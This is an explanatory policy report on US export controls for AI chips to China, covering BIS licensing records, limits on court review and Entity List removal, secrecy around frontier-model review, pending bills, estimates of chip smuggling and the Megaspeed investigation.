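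These records are good evidence of what BIS decided. Before the release, outsiders had to rely on leaks and general statements by officials. Now they can see that BIS was approving large sales, though well below what companies had requested. BIS did not necessarily refuse the other 2.6 million chips, since some applications may still have been pending.

The records are much weaker evidence of what reached China. BIS's tables are dated May 11, 2026, and mark the approved licenses "Approved, not shipped". In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told the committee that shipments had begun but there had been "very few". Nvidia said in November that it had "since stopped shipping H200s to China", which implies it had shipped some. Customs records could show how many it shipped and whether deliveries picked up after May, because chips bound for China must first enter the United States for testing and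 incur a tariff.

The records also don't prove that BIS approved the wrong buyers. Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) notes that the four companies the committee highlighted (Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD) are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, which is a serious reason to ask how BIS assessed them. But the list mainly restricts the Pentagon's own contracts and doesn't forbid chip sales. The Pentagon added some of the buyers only after BIS had approved their licenses, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026).

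The committee also said, based on public reports about the companies' diversion risks, that some of Nvidia's applications named "possible chip-smuggling fronts". An application can prove that Nvidia proposed to deal with a company, but not that the company smuggled anything. To judge BIS's decisions, the committee would need the agency's reasons, the conditions on each license and the results of any later inspections.

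### Why courts rarely overturn export decisions

A company that thinks a federal agency has treated it unfairly can usually sue under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). The act requires agencies to consult the public on many new rules and lets courts overturn decisions that are arbitrary or lack enough evidence. The Export Control Reform Act exempts nearly everything BIS does from these provisions. The exceptions concern penalties, so a company that BIS wants to fine has more procedural rights than one it wants to put on the Entity List.

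The exemption exists partly so that BIS can act quickly. If a court suspended a listing for two months while it studied the evidence, the company could stockpile chips in that time, and a later ruling for BIS wouldn't recover them. Judges also know less than intelligence agencies about foreign armies and their suppliers. But the exemption also means that if BIS makes a factual mistake, a court may never examine it.

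A textile company's lawsuit shows how little review remains. In July 2020, BIS put Changji Esquel, which runs a spinning mill in China's Xinjiang region, on the Entity List for using the forced labor of Muslim minorities. The company denied this and asked a court to suspend the listing. It argued that the act let BIS list companies over threats such as weapons and terrorism, but not over human rights.

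The company lost its appeal in July 2022. In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo*, Judge Katsas (2022) wrote for the court that it could consider only whether BIS had acted "ultra vires", or beyond its legal powers. To win on that ground, a company has to show that the agency plainly broke a "clear and mandatory" limit set by Congress. An ordinary mistake in reading the law isn't enough. The act's purposes for export controls include protecting human rights, and the Secretary may take other actions necessary to carry out the act, so the court found that Changji Esquel was unlikely to succeed.

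The company also argued that BIS had broken its own rule, which requires "specific and articulable facts" for a listing. The court doubted that it could hear such a claim and declined to examine the evidence. It did not decide whether the mill had used forced labor.

In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that courts should no longer defer to agencies' reasonable readings of ambiguous laws. Moloney (2025), in *BIS Meets Loper Bright*, warns that the ruling could expose Entity List decisions to more challenges, but expects courts to keep upholding BIS's broad view of national security. The ruling may affect Entity List decisions less than other agency decisions, because the test in Changji Esquel's case was already more favorable to the government than that deference.

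### Which challenges are still possible?

An ultra vires claim is more likely to succeed when Congress has given BIS a specific instruction. For example, one of the laws cited in the June 2026 letter to Anthropic requires a public comment process. If Commerce skipped that process, a developer could point to a specific instruction that Commerce had not followed, which Changji Esquel could not do.

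A company can also bring a constitutional claim. Changji Esquel alleged that BIS had denied it due process, meaning fair notice and a chance to respond, but the appeal didn't cover that claim. Such claims may be difficult for foreign companies because the Constitution doesn't necessarily protect a company with no property or business in the United States.

An American AI company is in a stronger position. GigaLaw's *Judge Says U.S. Ban Violated Anthropic’s First Amendment Rights* reports that, in a case outside export law, a federal judge found that the government had violated Anthropic's First Amendment rights by blacklisting it as a supply-chain risk. A developer could make a similar argument against an is-informed letter, but it would need evidence that officials were punishing its speech.

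Even if a court agrees to hear a case, the company may not see all the evidence, because BIS's rules let the agency give classified information to the judge in private. This protects intelligence sources and lets someone independent check the government's account, but the company can't respond to evidence it hasn't seen.

Companies can challenge the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), so those cases give some idea of how export decisions might fare under ordinary court review. On August 7, 2026, a federal judge temporarily barred the Pentagon from enforcing its listing of WuXi AppTec, a Chinese drug services company. Ropes & Gray (2026) reports that the judge found factual problems with all three of the Pentagon's reasons for the listing.

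An appeals court also sent back the listing of the drone maker DJI because the Pentagon had given "no publicly stated rationale" for part of its case, according to DealStreetAsia's *Chinese drone maker DJI gets fresh chance to escape Pentagon's blacklist*. In a related case about Hesai, another listed company, the court required the Pentagon to give companies a meaningful process. DJI and Hesai stayed on the list while their cases continued, according to Lit Daily's *Litigator of the Week* (2026).

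These cases suggest that judges can review national security decisions without taking them over, since the Pentagon can try again with better reasons. But they are an imperfect guide to export controls. A court that wrongly suspends a Pentagon listing may cause the department to buy from the wrong supplier for a while, whereas one that wrongly suspends an export control may let a foreign army get chips that the United States can't recover.

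### Getting off the Entity List

Suppose BIS puts Kerian Micro, the invented chip designer in Penang, on the Entity List for supplying a Chinese missile factory, but Kerian believes BIS has confused it with a similarly named company. A lawsuit would probably fail, so Kerian's best option is to ask the ERC to remove it from the list.

Kerian writes to the committee's chair, a Commerce official, with its reasons and any evidence. The published entry gives the legal basis for the listing and usually a sentence or two about the company's conduct. It doesn't include the underlying evidence, so Kerian has to guess which invoice or shipment to explain. Moloney notes that cooperating with the government and giving assurances of future compliance help. Doing so is harder for a company that says it did nothing wrong.

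BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744* requires the chair to send Kerian's removal request to every committee member, and the committee to vote within 30 days unless all the members agree to postpone. A majority could add Kerian to the list, but all the members must agree to remove it, so it stays on the list if Commerce, State and Energy accept its explanation and Defense doesn't.

Any of the three departments on Kerian's side, but not Kerian itself, could then take the matter to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, from there to a more senior review board, and finally to the president. The committee and the board don't need to be unanimous, so Defense's objection wouldn't necessarily prevail.

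The committee's reply has to state its decision and say that it is final, but the committee doesn't have to give reasons. By contrast, if BIS refuses to license a single shipment and the exporter appeals, the head of the agency has to explain the result in writing. Kerian would have a right to less explanation for a listing that affects its whole business.

Companies often stay on the list for years. Hefei Bitland, a Chinese electronics company that BIS listed on the same day as Changji Esquel, came off in October 2024, more than four years later. Moloney cites it and three companies that were listed for about three years as evidence that the 30-day deadline is unrealistic. But these periods run from listing, while the 30 days start only when the chair circulates a request. Without knowing when each company asked to be removed, outsiders can't tell whether the committee was slow or the company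 applied late.

Moloney recommends a 60-day deadline, more staff, and an explanation of the facts behind each listing. Publishing the date of each request would also help without revealing anything about the evidence. The Bureau of Industry and Security says the committee also reviews the whole list every year, so a company could come off the list without asking.

### If BIS sends a letter instead

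The ERC can also act by letter instead of adding a company to the list. It might tell ASE, the Taiwanese company that packages Kerian's chips, that shipments to Kerian now need a license. Kerian might learn only that its order was late. Its other suppliers could keep shipping, and its customers wouldn't see its name on a public list, so a letter could do it much less damage than a listing.

ASE could probably appeal its is-informed letter to the Under Secretary, who heads BIS, within 45 days of the date on the letter. Kerian lacked this right under the Entity List because BIS excludes decisions on Entity List removal from its ordinary appeals procedure, but BIS doesn't list is-informed letters among the exceptions. ASE could request an informal hearing, though the Under Secretary can refuse one. The license requirement would stay in force during the appeal unless the Under Secretary suspended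 it.

Kerian could argue that it was also directly affected and entitled to appeal. But the 45-day appeal period might end before Kerian heard about the letter, and ASE has little reason to contest it for one small customer.

The appeal isn't independent either, because the person who decides it, Kessler, runs the agency that sent the letter. It would have been even less use to Anthropic in June, when the Secretary of Commerce signed the letter himself, because Kessler would have had to overrule his own boss.

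### Demands to publish the frontier-model framework

An organization rejected as a trusted partner has fewer ways to contest the decision than Kerian, because it has no entry to dispute and no committee to write to. The voluntary framework for covered frontier models might describe how officials choose partners, but the White House has refused to publish it.

In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (August 2026), De Mooy accepted that the government should review powerful models before release and that some technical details should stay classified. But De Mooy objected that about 100 organizations had access to restricted models and no one had published the criteria for access. The article called for written reasons for decisions, an appeal to a different authority, and a maximum review period after which a developer could release its model. It also asked for annual figures on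 the number of models the government had reviewed and the results.

More than 25 organizations from the left and right wrote to the White House in September, asking it to release the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the letter, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). Several senators had also written to the administration for information, according to the Center for American Progress.

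The framework was still unpublished on September 10, CBS News reported. The government withheld it again in October in the Protect Democracy lawsuit.

The government has a reasonable case for keeping parts of the process secret. A developer that knew the exact tests could train a model to score just below the threshold. Hackers could use a published list of partners to choose whose accounts to steal, so a small water utility might not want to be named.

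But those arguments don't justify withholding everything. Officials have long published which chips and encryption products export rules cover while keeping their intelligence secret. The government could likewise publish the kinds of hacking ability that concern it, the qualifications it wants in a partner, and the number of organizations it rejects. The case for hiding every partner's name is also weaker because Anthropic itself named 11 of Project Glasswing's first members.

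### What pending bills would change

Congress could replace the informal process with a law, and several members have tried. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by early December.

- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
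- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, as revised, would let the regulator block a dangerous model but would set no binding federal safety standards for developers to meet.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

The MONITOR Act would make the government's power over releases more explicit. A developer could read the law, know that it needed approval and hold the regulator to the text, whereas under the present voluntary process a lab has to guess what will happen if it says no.

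Other bills focus on disclosure. According to De Mooy, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require transparency, independent audits and security testing for frontier systems. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders after it receives a report of a serious incident. Notifying Congress protects secrets better than publication does, but a rejected customer would learn nothing from it.

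The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need to restrict a model temporarily, but wants Congress to ensure that any such restriction comes with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a way for Congress to overturn it. It describes the FRONTIER Act and another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts at some of this.

If Congress creates a new regulator and says nothing about the APA, developers can normally challenge its decisions in court. If Congress instead copies the exemption in the Export Control Reform Act, a developer could have little more protection than Changji Esquel had. Customers could be left out either way, because a developer's right to contest a delayed release doesn't give a hospital the right to ask why it wasn't among the first users.

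The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January, would add controls on remote access to the Export Control Reform Act. BIS's decisions about who may rent a chip would then presumably be confidential and exempt from ordinary court review, like its decisions about who may buy one. This bill and the others will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them by January 3, 2027.

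## Does vetting keep chips from barred buyers?

Large numbers of advanced chips have reached China despite the American controls. Nvidia denied for years that its best chips were getting there, but on December 3, 2026, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) calls this Huang's first public acknowledgment of the smuggling.

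That doesn't necessarily mean BIS approved the wrong buyers. Until November 2026, most sales of advanced chips to companies in Singapore and Malaysia needed no license, so BIS had no application to review, and the seller was often the only one checking the buyer.

### How many chips have reached China?

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, estimates that smugglers moved about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

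The researchers extrapolated from known cases, modeling two kinds of smuggler: shell companies that buy small batches from resellers, and working cloud companies that buy chips in bulk and send some on to China. They ran the calculation many times with different plausible values for the number of companies and the size of their orders. They also found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s in total, but CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable.

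*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, gives a newer central estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. A chip's value in H100-equivalents is its peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic divided by the H100's, so a newer chip counts as more than one. The central estimate would be about a third of China's total AI computing power.

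Epoch AI reached this figure by combining two methods. In one, it added up the chips in indictments and news reports, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced the total to allow for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then raised it to allow for smuggling that nobody had noticed. The second adjustment matters most. Suppose 150,000 of the reported chips really reached China:

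If 80% of smuggling comes to light: 150,000 ÷ 0.8 = 187,500

If 10% comes to light: 150,000 ÷ 0.1 = 1.5 million

Epoch AI considered detection rates across this whole range because it had little evidence for choosing among them. In the other method, it multiplied the number of sellers in China's gray market by the number of chips each might sell. The central results were about 530,000 and 700,000.

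| Estimate | Period | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

These estimates aren't independent. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, started from CNAS's figure, and Epoch AI borrowed some of CNAS's assumptions about sellers. If CNAS misjudged the gray market, the other two estimates are probably wrong in the same direction.

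Trade statistics provide a separate check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling could explain the gap of more than $3 billion, but so could differences in record-keeping, for example if Malaysia recorded a shipment as going to Hong Kong and China recorded it as coming from Malaysia.

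Nobody has a good count of failed smuggling attempts, so these figures can't show what share of smuggling the controls prevent. Prices suggest that the controls have some effect. Epoch AI lists one deal in which chips that cost about $50 million from the manufacturer sold for $103 million, and another in which chips that cost $180 million sold for $230 million. But CNAS cites a 2024 *Financial Times* report that Nvidia's chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States, which is hard to explain if they were very scarce in China.

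### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed International is a cloud company in Singapore, founded in 2023, with data centers in Malaysia. *The New York Times* reported in 2025 that Megaspeed had split off from 7Road, a Chinese video game company. If it had remained part of a Chinese group, it would have needed a license for advanced chips under BIS's head-office test.

According to press reporting that Epoch AI quotes, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, in hardware worth at least $4.6 billion, by November 2025. Nvidia counted equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites:

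136,000 − 86,000 = 50,000

The other 50,000 may have gone to China, or they may have been in storage, in transit or at a site that Nvidia hadn't counted. Johnson mentions reports that put Megaspeed's deals with Nvidia at a much larger figure, $12 billion. Deals can include chips that the seller hasn't delivered, so the two figures don't necessarily conflict.

The official timeline comes from a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments (Department of Justice, 2026). Commerce noticed suspicious activity and opened an investigation in 2024. It asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June. That month, BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed in person and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. No charges were public as of December 1, 2026,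 according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026).

Jensen Huang testified that he learned of the government's investigation in 2024. He said Nvidia later found out that Megaspeed did not want it to look into some of the chips at its data centers. Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* that Huang maintained Nvidia had complied with export controls and was strengthening its safeguards. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it follows American and local law, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026).

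On November 23, 2026, BIS moved to put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion, but that BIS did not say any diversion had occurred. One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is reportedly a subsidiary of Alibaba, which says Apex has never diverted restricted chips.

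The listing came 17 months after the inspection. Until then, Nvidia's private list bound only Nvidia, and server makers and resellers had no public warning about Megaspeed. The listing may also be weaker than usual. Deutscher (2026), in *Congress scrutinizes Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia as Megaspeed restrictions raise questions*, says BIS reportedly left out a clause that stops most listed companies from buying lower-end graphics cards and high-bandwidth memory without a license. Megaspeed still needs a license for Nvidia's latest chips.

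### What Congress asked in November 2026

Congress took up the case after reports of a personal relationship between Jensen Huang and Alice Huang, whom American officials reportedly suspected of ties to Chinese intelligence. The Justice Department said in November that it had not concluded whether she was a spy.

Three Republican committee chairmen asked BIS head Jeffrey Kessler and two Nvidia executives, Jensen Huang and the company's general counsel, to appear before Congress, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Mast, and Crawford Send Second Request to Jensen Huang* (2026). Another chairman, Brett Guthrie, requested briefings from Nvidia and Commerce and questioned how well Nvidia's security controls worked.

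House Democrats gave the Commerce Department until December 1 to provide records on whether Nvidia had contacted investigators in the Megaspeed case and whether anyone had halted the investigation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

*The New York Times* had reported, citing unnamed officials, that Nvidia's general counsel emailed BIS staff about the case in August 2025 and said Kessler had given permission. The staff declined a meeting, and Kessler told them to handle the case "strictly by the book". Commerce says it handled the case that way. The two departments' joint statement did not allege wrongdoing by Nvidia or by Commerce officials.

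House members questioned Jensen Huang in private on December 1. CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* (2026) reports that he mostly answered "I do not recall" or "I don't know" during nearly 12 hours of questioning.

### Allegations, charges and convictions

The Justice Department says it has charged 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. A charge is only an accusation, and the best-known cases are at different stages.

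| Case | Scale | Legal status | Apparent weakness in the checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hao Global | 1,776 H100s | Guilty plea | The American buyer concealed the final destination |
| Supermicro employees | Servers worth $2.5 billion | Charged | An intermediary ordered more than it could use |
| Servers sold through Singapore | $390 million | Three people charged with fraud in 2025 | The declared user was allegedly false |
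| Megaspeed | About 50,000 chips unaccounted for | Under investigation, no public charges | Nvidia could not examine some of the chips |

Hao Global, a Texas company, and its owner pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. Epoch AI counts 1,776 chips in the case, based on the plea deal. A sale to an American company inside the United States is not normally an export, so a buyer like Hao Global can get chips without a BIS review. BIS or customs officers then have to catch the shipment as it leaves the country.

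Prosecutors accuse several employees of the American server maker Supermicro, including an executive, of selling servers to a company that passed them on to China. According to the indictment, servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025 alone, and the intermediary could not store or use most of what it ordered. Epoch AI estimates that the orders came to about 80,000 chips. At roughly one kilowatt each, these would need about 80 megawatts of electricity before cooling, so a seller could have asked the buyer to show where it would get the power. But a seller's checks are little use if its own employees are helping the smugglers, as prosecutors allege here.

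BIS is not publicly known to have approved the buyer after a full review in any of these cases. They are therefore better evidence about sales that skipped government vetting than about how well vetting works. The November 2026 license requirement subjects some such sales to review, so BIS can now refuse a company like Megaspeed before its chips ship.

### Inspections and the officers to do them

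An inspector can count chips, but BIS has few inspectors abroad. In 2023, one BIS export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. CNAS found that BIS's enforcement budget had fallen in real terms while its duties grew. The likely profits from three reported smuggling cases, about $140 million, were more than double BIS's annual enforcement budget. The White House asked Congress to raise BIS's total budget from $191 million to $313 million for 2026, and Congress provided $235 million.

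A visit can also reveal nothing. Allen, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told a House committee in 2025 that smugglers had shown inspectors substitute equipment when the real servers were already in China. Nvidia visited one customer in China because of the size of its $120 million order, but the broker who arranged the deal said the visitors wanted to make sure the equipment was properly installed.

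Host governments have to cooperate too, as GAO warned about China in 2008. Singapore sent police to the Megaspeed inspection, but says it received "limited information or assistance" when it asked the United States for help with its own investigation in September 2025. More inspectors would help less if the two governments didn't share their findings.

### What sellers could be required to do

Chip companies know more than BIS about their customers, but they make money from every sale. CNAS recommends stricter checks by chip companies and their distributors, and a requirement to notify BIS whenever someone exports, reexports or resells a controlled chip. BIS could then follow a chip through several owners. Jensen Huang told senators that Nvidia was learning about companies that may have worked with Megaspeed "through media reports", which suggests that Nvidia can't follow every chip on its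 own.

CNAS also proposes rewards for whistleblowers, modeled on a Securities and Exchange Commission program that pays 10% to 30% of the penalty. If a tip led to a $200 million fine, the informant could receive $20 million to $60 million. In April 2025, senators introduced a bill to create such a program. Rewards could be particularly useful in a case like Supermicro's, where employees may be the only people outside the scheme who can see that something is wrong.

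### Can a chip prove where it is?

CNAS wants chip designers to add software that lets an owner prove a chip is not in China. One method is to measure how quickly the chip answers a message from a server in a known place. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, and the message has to go there and back. If a server in Singapore gets an answer in 4 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 400 kilometers away:

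(4 ÷ 2) × 200 = 400

A chip in Shanghai would need at least 38 milliseconds to reply to a server in Singapore, about 3,800 kilometers away. A secret key stored in the chip can stop another computer from replying in its place, so a faster reply indicates that the chip is closer than Shanghai. A slow reply proves much less about the chip's location, because network congestion may have caused the delay.

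BIS could require chips to respond to regular location checks as a condition of a license, which it can now do for most buyers in Malaysia and Singapore. It could then send its few inspectors to the sites whose chips had stopped responding. But honest operators sometimes disconnect chips for security reasons, and a chip's location doesn't show who is using it. A Chinese company could remotely rent a chip in Johor that passes every check.

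The Chip Security Act, introduced in both houses of Congress in May 2025, would make location verification mandatory for controlled chips. It does not appear to have become law and, like the other pending bills, will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had developed optional location software for its customers, which smugglers would presumably not install.

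### The suspended ownership rule

BIS's affiliates rule of September 2025 applied a listed company's restrictions to any business in which listed parties together owned at least 50%. For example, if one listed company owned 30% of a business and another owned 25%, the rule would have covered the business because their combined stake was 55%. With a combined stake of 45%, the seller would only have had to treat the ownership as a warning sign.

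BIS suspended the rule that November as part of a trade truce in which China suspended some controls on rare earth minerals. The rule will return in January 2027 unless BIS extends the suspension again.

The rule would not have stopped Megaspeed's purchases in 2023 and 2024, because neither Megaspeed nor any known owner was on the list. It would matter more now, because BIS had to list seven companies individually, and the listing would not automatically cover an eighth if Megaspeed set one up. The new company would still need a license for advanced chips in the five countries, but it could buy many other American goods without one.

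### The cost to honest buyers

Most companies that buy chips aren't smugglers, so even a fairly accurate review will delay many honest ones. Suppose 200 companies in a country want advanced chips and 10 of them are fronts. If reviewers catch 8 of the fronts and wrongly suspect 10% of the other 190 companies, they will flag 27 companies, 19 of them honest, and still let two fronts buy chips.

BIS has not published the evidence outsiders would need to judge whether this cost is worthwhile in the five countries it added in November. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) notes that the rule includes no country-by-country account of diversion and does not establish what better enforcement of the existing controls might have achieved.

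Tighter controls can also make smuggling more profitable. In April 2025, Commerce began requiring licenses for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to sell legally in China. The *Financial Times* reported that smugglers brought more than $1 billion of AI chips into China between then and July. Some of that trade would have happened anyway, but buyers who lose a legal supply have more reason to turn to smugglers.

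### Do the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

Critics, including Nvidia, argue that keeping American chips out of China gives Huawei customers it would otherwise have to compete for. Huawei can spend the revenue on developing better chips, and Chinese programmers have a reason to improve the software for Huawei's chips. On this view, the United States gets a few years' advantage and then faces a stronger competitor.

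China has so far produced too few AI chips to offset the controls. IFP, a Washington think tank, expected China to make only 1–4% as much AI computing power as the United States in 2025 and 1–2% in 2026. It noted that Huawei did not plan to match the H200 until the end of 2027 at the earliest. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* adds that Huawei's chips have high defect rates and that many developers share the supply, which makes large training runs difficult. Of the 22 notable models that CNAS counted as developed entirely in China by 2025, only two were trained on Chinese chips.

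Selling more American chips to China might not slow Huawei much, because Beijing steers buyers toward domestic chips even when American ones are available. The sales would also have a drawback. IFP estimates that Chinese companies could use H200s to build supercomputers that rival the best American ones, though training on them would cost about 50% more.

These replies are strongest for the next year or two. China's output is low today mostly because it struggles to make advanced chips, a difficulty that depends on the separate controls on chipmaking equipment. If Chinese factories overcome it, the customers and software Huawei gained in the meantime will make it a more serious competitor. Smuggling weakens both sides' case, since a Chinese company that can get Nvidia chips illegally is less constrained by the controls and has less need to buy from Huawei.
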